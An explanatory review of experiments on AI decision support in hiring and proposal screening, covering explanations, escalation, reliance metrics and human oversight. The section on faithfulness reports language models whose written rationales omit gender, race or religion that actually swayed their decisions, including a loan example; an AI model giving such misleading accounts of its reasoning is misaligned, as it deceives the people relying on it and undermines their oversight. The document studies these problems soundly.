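# Explanations, escalation and shared human–AI decisions in management: what experiments can tell designers

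## The design choices and how experiments score them

AI decision support is software that proposes a decision to a person who can accept or reject it. Managers now receive such proposals on whom to interview, which projects to fund, what prices to charge and who should work which shift. The practice is already common in hiring. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which more than 55% of US human resource leaders used predictive algorithms.

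Suppose a recruiter reviewing applications sees "reject" beside one of them, a recommendation from an AI system that has compared the résumé with the job description. She can follow the recommendation or override it and invite the applicant. Her decision depends partly on her own judgment and partly on choices the system's designer made beforehand.

One design choice is the explanation, meaning anything the system displays with a recommendation to show the reasons for it. A recruiter who sees only the word "reject" has a black-box recommendation. Another choice is the escalation rule, which determines which cases pass from the AI to a person, or from one person to another. The system might reject the weakest applications on its own and send the recruiter only the close ones, perhaps without a recommendation (an abstention). The designer also chooses the hybrid decision structure, which sets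 who judges, in what order, and whose judgment is final. A recruiter who must record her own verdict before she sees "reject" works in a different structure from one who sees it immediately, even if the model and the explanation are the same. European Union law limits some of these choices by requiring human oversight of certain hiring systems.

### Four kinds of explanation

Some models are simple enough to read, so the model itself is the explanation. Suppose the system gives two points for each year of relevant experience and five for a required licence, and recommends rejecting applicants who score below twenty. The recruiter can redo the sum and see exactly where the applicant fell short.

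Most models in use are too large for that, so designers often list the factors that most affected the output. Once the model has produced an output, methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate how far each input pushed it up or down. The recruiter might see that a gap in employment counted heavily against the applicant and a degree counted slightly in favour. Such a list approximates the model and usually leaves out how the factors combined.

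A narrative explanation is a rationale written by a language model, such as "The applicant's experience is mostly in retail, but the job requires work with corporate clients." It reads like a note from a colleague. The model may have made the recommendation itself, or it may have been given one and asked to justify it.

Language models can also display their reasoning, or chain of thought, which is the intermediate text they generate before answering. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, distinguish this text from explanation methods because it is meant to improve the model's performance, not to persuade or inform a reader. The distinction is less clear in practice, because commercial products abridge the reasoning they show, and Chen and colleagues streamlined the raw text in the same way for their participants.

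### Whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful when it describes the process that produced the answer. A points score is faithful because the points themselves determine the answer, but an explanation written by a language model has to be tested. The usual test is to change one detail of the input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation gives that detail as a reason.

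In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran this test on the recruiter's task. They had six language models decide whether to interview a candidate, using 1,336 pairings of a résumé with a job description. They made two versions of each pairing that differed in one attribute, for example by changing "Neil" to "Neila" or swapping the pronouns. They reported an attribute as a hidden influence if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and was cited as a justification in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. Gender met both criteria in five of the six models, always in favour of women, and race did in four, always in favour of candidates with Black-sounding names or affiliations. These attributes shifted the interview rate by about 3 to 5 percentage points.

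In one example from the loan task, two applications had identical finances and differed only in a single sentence about religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other, without citing religion as a reason in either case. The debt-to-income ratio was treated as an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval.

The method has weaknesses. A language model judged whether an attribute counted as a stated reason. It matched human annotators on 84% of a test sample, and its errors leaned towards finding reasons that people did not see. Some paired versions may also have differed in more than the intended attribute, despite a filter that removed 42% of candidate attributes. The six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the effect sizes may not hold for current ones. But separate work on the same résumés supports the pattern.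 Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found gaps of up to 12% in interview rates once they added realistic details such as company names and strict hiring quotas, and the chain of thought showed no sign of these gaps.

According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a review of this research, displayed reasoning tends to reflect how the model reached its answer when the model needs that reasoning to get the answer right. A long calculation fits that description, but a yes or no on a résumé probably doesn't, since the model could give it without writing anything first.

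An explanation can be useful to the recruiter without faithfully describing what led to the "reject". If the stated reason is that the applicant lacks a licence, she can check this against the résumé. But she can't infer that gender played no part just because the explanation doesn't mention it.

### Counting right and wrong reliance

If we assume for now that every application has a correct answer that someone will eventually learn, each recommendation the recruiter receives ends in one of four ways.

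| | She follows it | She overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | Correct decision | Underreliance |
| The AI was wrong | Overreliance | Productive override |

Overreliance means following a wrong recommendation, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. A productive override corrects an AI error. The recruiter's best source of productive overrides is private information, meaning relevant facts that the AI lacks. She may have met the applicant, or know that the team has just lost its only German speaker.

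How often a person agrees with an AI reveals little about how many of her decisions are correct. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example of ten decisions in which the AI is right on seven. A person who follows seven of the ten recommendations can get 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the decisions right, depending on which seven she follows. A company that monitors only the override rate would see 30% in all four cases.

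Ratings of trust are no better as a substitute. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge the fat content of meals with help from a simulated AI. Participants were better at spotting the AI's errors when it explained its answers with similar examples, but they preferred and trusted the explanation that listed ingredients and applied a rule. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 27 students visual puzzles and showed them the AI's answer, then its explanation. Seeing the answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Seeing the explanation raised the students' confidence, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

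Studies that measure overreliance don't all count it the same way. If the recruiter had already decided to turn down a good applicant before she saw the AI's mistaken "reject", a broad count would include this as overreliance because she ended up with a wrong recommendation, while a narrower count would exclude it because the AI changed nothing. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses the narrower count, defining overreliance as the share of wrong AI recommendations that people switched to, among those they had first disagreed with. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise defines reliance only for cases where the human and AI recommendations differ. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that ten used the broad count, ten looked only at disagreements and two used a third scheme. Two papers that both report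 a 30% overreliance rate may therefore be describing quite different behaviour.

### From reliance to accuracy

For yes/no decisions the four outcomes combine into a short formula. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, the share of applications on which its recommendation is right. The recruiter overrides a share *u* of those right recommendations and spoils them, so correct decisions survive on *a*(1 − *u*) of all applications. The AI is wrong on the remaining 1 − *a*. She overrides a share *o* of these, and since there are only two possible answers, every such override lands on the correct one. That adds (1 − *a*)*o*. Together:

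final accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*o*

Schoeffer and colleagues write the same sum as correct adherence plus correct overriding. Subtracting *a* gives the recruiter's net contribution, (1 − *a*)*o* − *au*, which is the errors she removes minus the errors she adds.

If a recruiter reviews 100 applications with *a* = 0.80, *u* = 0.10 and *o* = 0.40, the AI is right on 80 of them, and she wrongly overrides it on 8 of those. She also corrects 8 of its 20 errors. Her final accuracy is therefore 80%, the same as the AI's alone, even though she catches two in five of its errors and rarely overrides a correct recommendation.

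A more accurate AI makes it harder for her to improve on its recommendations. If *a* = 0.95 and *o* is still 0.40, the AI makes 50 wrong recommendations in 1,000 applications and she corrects 20 of them. To be more accurate than the AI alone, she must override fewer than 20 of the 950 right ones, which means keeping *u* below about 2.1%. If she still overrides 10% of the right recommendations, she turns 95 correct decisions into errors and final accuracy falls to 87.5%.

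If she has no idea which recommendations are wrong, *u* and *o* both equal the same rate *r*, and the formula for final accuracy becomes *a* − *r*(2*a* − 1). When the AI is right more than half the time, the more she overrides, the further final accuracy falls below *a*. For example, if she overrides a random 10% of the recommendations from an AI that is 80% accurate, final accuracy drops to 74%.

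Complementarity means that a human and an AI together outperform whichever of them is better alone. Schoeffer and colleagues use a looser test that compares the pair only with the AI. The difference matters when the person is more accurate than the AI. For example, a recruiter might be right 90% of the time unaided, but only 85% of the time with help from an AI that is right 80% of the time. The pair passes the looser test, even though the company loses accuracy by adding the AI. Buçinca and colleagues noted in 2020 that human–AI teams often did worse than the AI alone, and so failed even the looser test.

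In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, students answered logic questions from the American law school admission test after seeing AI answers that were right 60% of the time. Students who also saw a narrative explanation kept 89.2% of the right answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475, or 72.5%, which is the accuracy the researchers report. Students who saw only the AI's answer kept 62.5% and corrected 27.5%, and ended at 48.5%. Because the questions were multiple-choice, *o* here counts only the wrong answers that students replaced with the right one. The explanation group clearly beat the AI's 60%, but it is unknown whether it achieved complementarity in the full sense, because no group answered these questions without AI.

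The same kind of explanation did not have this effect on visual puzzles. Students with a narrative explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest figure of any group, although the differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance. One plausible reason, suggested by Cohen and colleagues, is that a verbal argument is harder to check against a picture than against a verbal question. The two studies also used different AI models, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to the task alone.

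Sometimes the two terms of the formula cancel. In the preliminary results of *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people followed 83.8% of right recommendations when shown a predicted outcome, against 81.6% across all versions of the display. They overrode 29.1% of wrong ones, against 35.1%. The predicted outcome made people more likely to follow both right and wrong recommendations, but accuracy barely changed, so a designer measuring only accuracy would have missed this effect.

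The formula counts every error equally, but managers care about what each error costs, and hiring someone who cannot do the job may cost a very different amount from losing someone who could. The formula also treats *u* and *o* as fixed. People tend to defer more to a system that is usually right, so improving the AI is likely to change both numbers.

### What randomisation establishes

Recruiters who happen to use explanations may differ from those who do not in experience, workload or the kind of post they fill, so comparing the two groups is a poor test of explanations. If recruiters are instead assigned at random to see explanations or not, the groups differ at the outset only by chance, in both measured and unmeasured traits. Researchers can then calculate how large a difference chance would be likely to produce, and attribute a larger one to the display.

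Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 752 people, in the role of hiring managers, to see no AI reasoning, a brief version or an extensive one. The three groups did not differ significantly in age, gender, employment, income, education, or knowledge of and trust in AI. This is reassuring, but the main reason to trust comparisons between the groups is the random assignment. The researchers did not randomise the order of the decisions, so everyone made twenty without private information and then twenty with it. Some of the improvement between the two halves could therefore come from practice. Comparing that improvement across the three groups avoids this problem.

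Random assignment does not make a small study precise, either. Cohen and colleagues had 20 students per group, too few to determine which display worked better on the puzzles, even though the recovery rate was 37.5% in one group and 16.2% in another.

Most of these studies are laboratory tasks, which here include online experiments with paid volunteers. Laboratory studies can report *u* and *o* only because the researcher knows the correct answers. Chen and colleagues generated theirs from a formula with three ratings per candidate, and Cohen and colleagues picked the questions so that the AI would fail on exactly four in ten. The drawback is that these tasks are less like real work. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Twenty also had participants decide once before seeing the AI's advice and again after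 it. This makes reliance easy to measure but, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out, many real decisions are not made this way.

A field experiment randomises inside real operations, with people who may not know that they are part of a study. In the classic hiring experiment, which predates AI, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers identical résumés under different names. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) recounts that résumés with White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with African American names. No laboratory task could show so directly what employers do. A firm could test an explanation the same way, by showing it to a random half of its recruiters on live applications. It usually could not score their decisions as neatly as a laboratory study can, because nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. The firm would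 have to use outcomes it can see, such as how long the new hires stay.

Observational data are the records that a company keeps anyway, with no random assignment. They can cover years of decisions and thousands of overrides by people whose jobs depend on the result. But managers choose when to override. If the applicants for whom the recruiter overrode a "reject" turn out well, her private information may be the reason, or she may have dared to override only for applicants whose strength was obvious to anyone. To get around this, researchers look for a change that was close to accidental, such as a new system that reached some branches months before others. Their estimate then depends on the early and late branches having followed the same trend beforehand, which researchers can only partly confirm from the records.

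## Screening innovation proposals with and without written AI reasons

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for people who use technology to tackle social problems. Its 2024 competitions drew more than 2,200 applications. Staff read the applications first and remove roughly half, and outside judges score the rest. The staff could no longer keep up with the volume, so Solve agreed to test whether a language model could help with the first screening.

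*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting field experiment. The researchers drew 48 proposals at random from the 531 that Solve received for a competition on health equity, and asked 228 people to pass or reject them. Seventy-two were experts, meaning Solve's staff, reviewers and affiliates. The other 156 were "community screeners", made up of 113 business undergraduates and 43 members of a leadership programme for students and recent graduates from low-income backgrounds. On average, 63 people judged each proposal, for a total of 3,002 decisions.

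### Three conditions and five criteria

In the control condition, screeners decided without an AI recommendation. In the black-box condition, they saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal on each of Solve's criteria. In the narrative condition, they saw the same recommendations with a written rationale. Each person worked in two of the three conditions, chosen and ordered at random, so practice and fatigue should have affected all three about equally.

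Screeners in every condition, including the control, could open an AI-written summary of the proposal in a separate tab. The experiment therefore measures what recommendations and rationales add for people who already have some AI help with the reading.

Solve's rubric has five criteria, and a proposal that fails any of them is rejected. Lane and colleagues call three of them objective: whether the solution has reached at least the prototype stage, whether it addresses the challenge question, and whether it is based on technology. They call the other two subjective because Solve's regular screeners said they settle them by opinion or gut instinct. These are whether the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether its quality justifies an outside reviewer's time. The division is rough, since two people could easily disagree about whether a solution addresses the question,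 and anyone can check whether an application is complete.

GPT-4 assessed each criterion separately, with examples of Solve's decisions from the previous year in the prompt. It wrote out its reasoning, then a short rationale, then a percentage for how likely the proposal was to meet the criterion. The researchers converted the percentages into recommendations by requiring at least 75% on every criterion, and 20 of the 48 proposals passed. They chose this threshold, which they call somewhat arbitrary, because Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the submissions. They warn that the percentages are not true probabilities. They also treat the rationales as plausible justifications and do not claim that they describe how GPT-4 reached its answer, so the narratives may not be faithful in the sense used earlier.

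### How far the screeners followed GPT-4

Lane and colleagues compared each decision with GPT-4's recommendation. The "no AI" column below shows how often people's decisions matched a recommendation they had not seen.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Black-box | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |

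People who saw an AI recommendation were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. The size and direction of this effect depend heavily on the 75% threshold. Judging from the table, screeners without AI rejected about three proposals in ten, while GPT-4 recommended rejecting nearly six in ten, so anyone who moved towards its recommendations would reject more. A lower threshold might have made the same screeners more lenient.

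GPT-4's recommendation alone accounted for most of the change in people's decisions. Adding its reasons made no detectable difference when it recommended a pass, or when it recommended rejection on an objective criterion. But when it recommended rejection on a subjective criterion, people followed it 12 percentage points more often if they could read its reasons. Experts were influenced as much as students.

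A plausible reason is that screeners can look up whether a prototype exists without needing an argument. It is much harder to check whether a proposal is good enough for an outside reviewer. A bare "fail" on quality gives the screener little information, while a paragraph explaining that the business plan is vague at least sounds like evidence.

The researchers also recorded mouse activity in three of the four sessions, all but the one with Solve's staff, and used clicks as a sign of how deeply a screener engaged with a proposal. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds, people who clicked more were more likely to override it, especially in the narrative condition. Lane and colleagues reported in August 2024 that when the grounds were subjective, people who clicked more were more likely to agree with GPT-4, particularly in the black-box condition.

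The click data cannot show that closer reading helps people catch factual errors but not errors of taste, because the researchers did not randomly assign how much people clicked. As they suggest, a screener who already doubts a recommendation may click around to find grounds for overriding it. Rejecting a proposal also required people to select the criterion it had failed, which may have added a click to every rejection. Finally, overriding a recommendation does not necessarily improve the decision.

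### How the interpretation changed

The main outcome in the 2024 paper was whether a screener passed or rejected a proposal. This could show that the narratives swayed screeners, but not whether their decisions improved. Lane and colleagues concluded that AI could standardise decisions on objective criteria and should complement human judgment on subjective ones. They already warned that people sometimes accepted the narratives uncritically. Still, a summary by the D^3 Institute at Harvard, one of the research centres behind the study, presented AI tools as "sounding boards" for subjective decisions.

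A year later, the same team retitled the paper *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* and added a measure of quality (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). Screeners in both AI conditions outperformed those without AI. Narratives increased compliance but did not improve performance over black-box recommendations. The "paradox" is that people exercised less oversight when they received explanations meant to help them oversee the AI. Compliance was higher when the rationale was persuasive and when GPT-4's assessments on the different criteria fitted together, which suggests that people took coherence as a sign of correctness. The researchers also saw signs that narratives led people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

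The 2026 version goes further, according to the trade press. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the researchers as finding that black-box recommendations improved decision quality but narrative explanations did not. Narratives made people especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, so they turned down substantially more good proposals. The researchers attribute this to fewer productive overrides, because people read the persuasive text instead of checking the application themselves. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's blog post on the same version, adds that narratives also reduced the number of weak proposals that got through, which would mean that they mostly exchanged one kind of error for another.

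In the 2025 version, the narrative condition did better than no AI, but in the 2026 version it did not. Both versions cover the same 228 people and 48 proposals, and the overall agreement rates that Okoone gives match those of 2024, so the difference probably lies in how the researchers scored or analysed the decisions. This comparison deserves limited confidence because it changed so much without new data. The finding that narratives increased compliance without improving on black-box recommendations is more reliable, since it appears in both versions.

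A significant improvement in one group and a non-significant one in another do not establish that the groups differ. The relevant comparison for a designer is between narrative and black-box, and there the 2025 version found no gain from the narrative, rather than a loss.

Okoone reports that the researchers link the pull towards rejection to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. The early figures support this only weakly. People moved further towards GPT-4's rejections than towards its passes, but they already agreed with 78% of the passes, so there was less disagreement to remove. Seeing a recommended pass closed 10 of the 22 percentage points of disagreement (45%). A black-box rejection, which came without reasons, closed 22 of 62 points (35%), and a rejection with a narrative closed 27 of 62 (44%). By this rough measure, rejections without reasons were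 less persuasive than passes, and rejections with narratives were about as persuasive as passes.

### Whether the narratives or the recommendations were at fault

Following an AI more often should improve decisions if the AI is usually right. Suppose experts would agree with 70% of GPT-4's rejections and narratives persuade people to follow ten more of them, picked at random. Seven of the ten would be right and three wrong, so overall decision quality would rise even though wrongful rejections also rose.

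Something else must have kept quality flat. The narratives may have been most convincing where GPT-4 was wrong, in which case the explanations caused the damage and removing them would help. Or experts may have agreed with only about half of GPT-4's rejections, perhaps because the 75% threshold was too strict. Then anything that made people follow those rejections would have added as many errors as it removed, and Solve could fix the problem by lowering the threshold. The drop in productive overrides is consistent with both explanations, because people who override less will correct fewer errors either way. Telling them apart would require the accuracy of GPT-4's rejections and how often people followed the right and wrong ones in each condition. Neither Wright nor Okoone gives these figures.

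### What counted as a good decision

According to Okoone, a decision in this experiment counted as correct if it matched the judgment of four human experts. The study did not track which projects later attracted funding or improved anyone's health. The 2024 paper argued that creative evaluation has no single correct answer, and that quality can be hard to measure even after an idea has been carried out. A panel of four can also split evenly, and it may share the screeners' biases. If the experts also undervalued unconventional proposals, the study would count some mistaken rejections as correct.

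The benchmark has a subtler problem, because GPT-4's prompts contained examples of Solve's past decisions. If the four experts applied the same house standard, black-box recommendations could improve agreement with the panel just by reminding students what Solve usually accepts. That is useful to Solve, but it differs from recognising promising innovations. Wright and Okoone both describe the 228 participants as experienced evaluators, but more than two thirds were students or recent graduates.

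The number of proposals also limits the findings. GPT-4 recommended rejecting 28 of them, and the panel would have advanced only some of those. Any claim about wrongful rejections therefore depends on at most 28 proposals, however many people judged them. One or two unusually persuasive rationales could account for much of the effect. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one might make fewer wrong recommendations but give more fluent reasons for them.

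Time pressure is perhaps the biggest obstacle to applying the results elsewhere. The interface gave screeners a two-and-a-half-minute countdown for each proposal. GPT-4's rationales ran to around 200 words per criterion, so reading all five meant reading about 1,000 words, which would take most adults longer than the countdown. Decision times did not differ between the conditions, so any time screeners spent on the rationales came out of their time for the application, and reading them almost inevitably replaced some checking.

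Participants also had little to gain from checking, since they received course credit or between $15 and $20 regardless of accuracy. An investment committee that spends a week on each of five finalists has the time and motive to test an AI's reasons. Okoone notes that the researchers suggest studying such later-stage decisions in future work.

For first-stage screening, however, the experiment is quite realistic. The two kinds of error have different consequences there. If a weak proposal passes, an outside judge spends some time reading it and can still reject it, whereas nobody at Solve looks again at a good proposal that fails. A measure of quality that counts both errors equally would therefore understate the harm done by a tool that shifts people towards rejection. The same shift might be welcome in fraud detection or safety inspection, where missing a problem is the more serious error.

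Solve normally guards against hasty rejections by having two people screen each proposal independently and meet if they disagree. The experiment tested individual decisions, but its figures suggest how AI recommendations might affect this safeguard. Without AI, a screener rejected about 38% of the proposals that GPT-4 would reject. If two screeners decided independently at that rate, they would both reject 14% of these proposals, which would be dropped without discussion. With black-box recommendations the share would be 36%, and with narratives 42%. These figures are rough because some proposals are easier to reject than others, but they still show that a second reviewer adds less protection when both have read the same recommendation.

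### Whether more persuasive narratives do more harm

If people follow narratives because the text is persuasive, they should follow a more persuasive text more often. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people recruited online. Using a short table of facts, half judged whether a person earned more than a certain amount, and half judged whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. For each task, one group saw only the prediction. Three other groups also read a narrative explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

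These tasks avoid some of the problems at Solve. The correct answers are on record, so no panel is needed, and participants learned after each decision whether they were right. The text appeared word by word, and participants could answer only once it was complete, which made the text harder to skip.

The researchers had predicted that more persuasion would lower accuracy, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Narratives increased reliance on the model whether it was right or wrong. So people defer more to an AI that gives reasons, even when they don't have to read a proposal in two and a half minutes and even when they regularly find that the AI makes mistakes.

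The flat accuracy is not very reassuring, because we would expect it even if narratives made people defer more without making them any better at spotting errors. GPT-4o was right on roughly 70% of the cases. By the formula in the previous section, people who override such a model five percentage points less often, without knowing when it is wrong, gain only two points of accuracy, which an experiment with 40 people per group could easily miss.

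Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive narratives may have slowed people down and made it harder to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. The researchers had not planned these analyses, so the results need testing in another experiment before designers rely on them. The extreme version also contained exaggerated and manipulative language, and participants may have reacted to the tone instead of the argument.

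### Factor lists and eye movements

The problem also occurs with explanations that aren't written in prose. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people to classify prices with help from an AI, and showed some of them how individual features had contributed to its output. They then looked at cases where someone abandoned an initially correct answer for the AI's wrong one. This is narrower than overreliance as defined earlier, since it excludes people who were wrong from the start.

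The explanations had two opposing effects. They made the system seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer such mistakes. But people who found the system transparent also considered it more competent and assigned it more of the responsibility for the decision, and both attitudes were associated with more mistakes. No similar pattern appeared when the AI was right and the person was initially wrong. An average effect near zero can therefore hide that some users check more carefully and others less carefully.

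Matschak and colleagues randomised who saw an explanation, but not how much anyone trusted the AI. People who trust it more may differ in other ways that also affect their mistakes, such as how much they know about prices. The evidence for the explanations' overall effect is therefore stronger than the evidence that they have this effect by changing trust and responsibility.

Eye tracking shows checking more directly than clicks or questionnaires do. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a study of AI advice on shift plans, participants who received explanations looked more at the explanation and less at the plan they had to decide on. Lane and colleagues suspect this same substitution. Yet these participants accepted no more advice than before and were no more confident.

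The researchers infer from the unchanged behaviour that the explanations were not prominent and concise enough. Participants generally welcomed them, and several said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice.

### When written reasons helped

The clearest result in favour of narratives comes from Cohen and colleagues, who used law school questions. Only the group given narrative explanations beat the AI. People reached 72.5% accuracy with the AI's narratives, 55.5% with explanations written by human experts, and 47.0% with a display of the AI's probability for each answer. The narratives came from ChatGPT-5, a much newer model than the one used at Solve.

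On the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected the most errors, and those who saw narratives corrected the fewest. But the differences just missed the conventional 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.055), so Cohen and colleagues do not claim that any of the displays outperformed the AI's answer alone. The groups also received answers from different models, so one group may have faced errors that were easier to spot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied both answers and narratives, while a specialised puzzle-solving model supplied the probabilities.

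The stated reasons may be easier to check for the law questions than for Solve's proposals. A law question contains all its premises in a short text, so a reader can catch a bad argument by rereading a few lines. At Solve, the premises were scattered through an application that screeners had no time to read closely. On the subjective criteria, where the 12-point effect appeared, often no line in the application could prove a rationale wrong.

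None of these experiments varied how easy the reasons were to check, so this remains a conjecture. Solve could test it by giving a random half of its screeners ten minutes per proposal, or by having each rationale cite the passage it relies on. According to Okoone, the researchers also suggest showing reasons for passing and for rejecting side by side. A screener would then have to go back to the application to decide between them.

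## Screening job applicants when the manager knows something the AI does not

At Solve, GPT-4 and the screeners judged the same written application. But a hiring manager who has interviewed an applicant has evidence the AI does not have, which should make it easier for her to tell when to override it. Chen and colleagues tested whether people still use such private information after reading the AI's reasoning.

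### A hiring task with a missing score

The 752 participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific, played hiring managers. Each candidate had three ratings from 1 to 5, for education, experience and personality fit. The fit rating represented what a manager learns by meeting a candidate. The researchers used a logistic model to determine who should be hired, which turns a weighted sum of the ratings into a probability. The weights were 1 for education, 1.2 for experience and 1.5 for fit, so fit counted most.

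Participants had to use ten past hiring decisions to work out what mattered. The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the same ten decisions but was never given a fit score. Participants saw no fit score for their first 20 candidates, then saw one for each of the next 20. The researchers chose the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the fit score but less accurate than people with it. A sensible manager would therefore rely on the AI for the first 20 candidates and give more weight to her own judgment for the next 20.

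For every candidate, participants recorded a decision before they saw the AI's recommendation and a final decision afterwards. Each correct decision, initial or final, earned 7.5 cents, so they had a reason to take both seriously. Deciding before seeing advice can itself be a safeguard, but here it served to rule out the possibility that an AI's reasoning sways people only because they read it before forming a view of their own. If the reasoning still swayed people who had already committed to an answer, there had to be another cause as well.

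Before the second half, the researchers told all participants that the AI lacked the fit score, and trained them again on the ten past cases with the fit scores filled in. Without this step, participants might have deferred too much because they assumed the AI had already taken fit into account. The researchers would then have learned little about the effect of the AI's reasoning, because the mistake would have been about its inputs.

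### What participants read

One group saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking" and then the recommendation. A second group read one paragraph of reasoning, and a third read three paragraphs, each with a separate argument for the same conclusion. The text appeared word by word, and participants could not answer until it had finished. The spinner ran for as long as the single paragraph took to appear, so waiting time cannot explain a difference between the first two groups. The three paragraphs took longer to appear.

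Chen and colleagues used a prompt to condense Gemini's raw reasoning into three reasons supporting the final decision, written in the first person as if the model were still working out the answer. In the prompt for the brief version, they required a clear and unambiguous decision and ruled out phrases such as "difficult to decide".

Raw reasoning often contains doubts and self-corrections, and the researchers had thought that showing it might help people judge when the AI was wrong. The condensed text in the experiment kept little of that doubt. It was closer to the narrative explanations at Solve, which made a one-sided case for a conclusion. The results therefore apply to the summaries that commercial products show, and may not hold for a full transcript.

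In one example, a candidate was rated 1 for education and 3 for experience. The brief text said that hiring this candidate would be hard to justify because the firm had turned down someone with the same experience and a much better education. But among the ten past cases, the firm had also hired someone with the same good education and even less experience. Two other applicants had identical ratings for education and experience, and only one of them got the job. We would expect such contradictions if an unseen third score mattered, but participants who read the brief text saw no hint of them.

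### More agreement and a smaller gain

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without the fit score | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with the fit score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the fit score | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

When participants had the fit score, those who read reasoning agreed with the AI about 4 percentage points more often than those who did not (p < 0.001 for both brief and extensive reasoning). In the first half the differences were smaller, and the one for brief reasoning just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Agreement did not differ between the brief and extensive groups in either half, so designers can't expect shortening the text to solve the problem.

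Every group became much more accurate with the fit score. But the gain was 2.0 points smaller with brief reasoning (p = 0.042) and 3.2 points smaller with extensive reasoning (p = 0.002). Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning led people to trust the AI too much and make less use of their own knowledge.

### Whether final accuracy fell

A smaller gain can still lead to an equally good result. Suppose people given no reasoning improved from 60% accuracy to 78.2%, and people given extensive reasoning improved from 63.2% to the same 78.2%. The gains would be 18.2 and 15.0 points, as reported, but the reasoning would have helped in the first half and done no harm in the second.

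This possibility matters because Chen and colleagues report that reasoning brought modest accuracy gains when people and the AI had the same information. In that half the AI was the better judge, so following it more often made sense. A designer whose managers have private information needs to know how accurate their final decisions are, whatever their starting point.

The agreement rates help narrow this down. Extensive reasoning raised first-half agreement with the AI by 2.0 points. If it only ever moved people towards the AI, it can have raised first-half accuracy by at most 2.0 points, even if the AI was right every time someone moved. The extensive group therefore began at most 2.0 points ahead of the group without reasoning and then gained 3.2 points less, so it must have finished between 1.2 and 3.2 points behind. Brief reasoning raised first-half agreement by 1.3 points, and by the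 same calculation that group finished between 0.7 and 2.0 points behind.

By this estimate, reasoning lowered final accuracy, though probably by less than the difference in gains suggests. A manager who had the fit score and screened 100 candidates would make perhaps one to three more mistakes after reading the extensive text. But the estimate depends on an assumption that may be wrong, because some participants may have overridden the AI when they found its argument weak. First-half accuracy could then have risen by more than agreement did. The calculation also ignores sampling error, and the p-values above apply to the gains, not to final accuracy.

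Comparing agreement rates in the second half avoids the problem, since the comparison doesn't depend on where participants started. It is strong evidence that reasoning made people defer more to an AI they knew lacked the most heavily weighted score. There is weaker evidence that this made them less accurate.

### How close the task is to hiring

The researchers designed the fit score to be valuable, and participants received it as a number on the same scale as the other ratings, after training on how to use it. Real interviewers have impressions, which may be vague and may predict job performance less well than the interviewers think. If a firm's interviewers are poor judges of character, a text that makes them defer to the AI could improve its hiring. The experiment found that people underuse private information known to be good, but this doesn't give managers a reason to trust their impressions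 more in general.

Participants were also never told whether they had been right. The researchers withheld this feedback so that the groups would not learn at different rates, but as a result participants could not find out from experience how often the AI was wrong in the second half. Firms get such feedback late and only about the people they hire, so the experiment may be fairly close to practice in this respect.

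The sample had more hiring experience than online samples often do. Between 58% and 66% of each group reported some, although the question covered experience of any kind and few of these people are likely to screen applicants for a living. Chen and colleagues think that, compared with this sample, experts might trust their own knowledge more or might be more easily swayed by reasoning in the jargon of their field.

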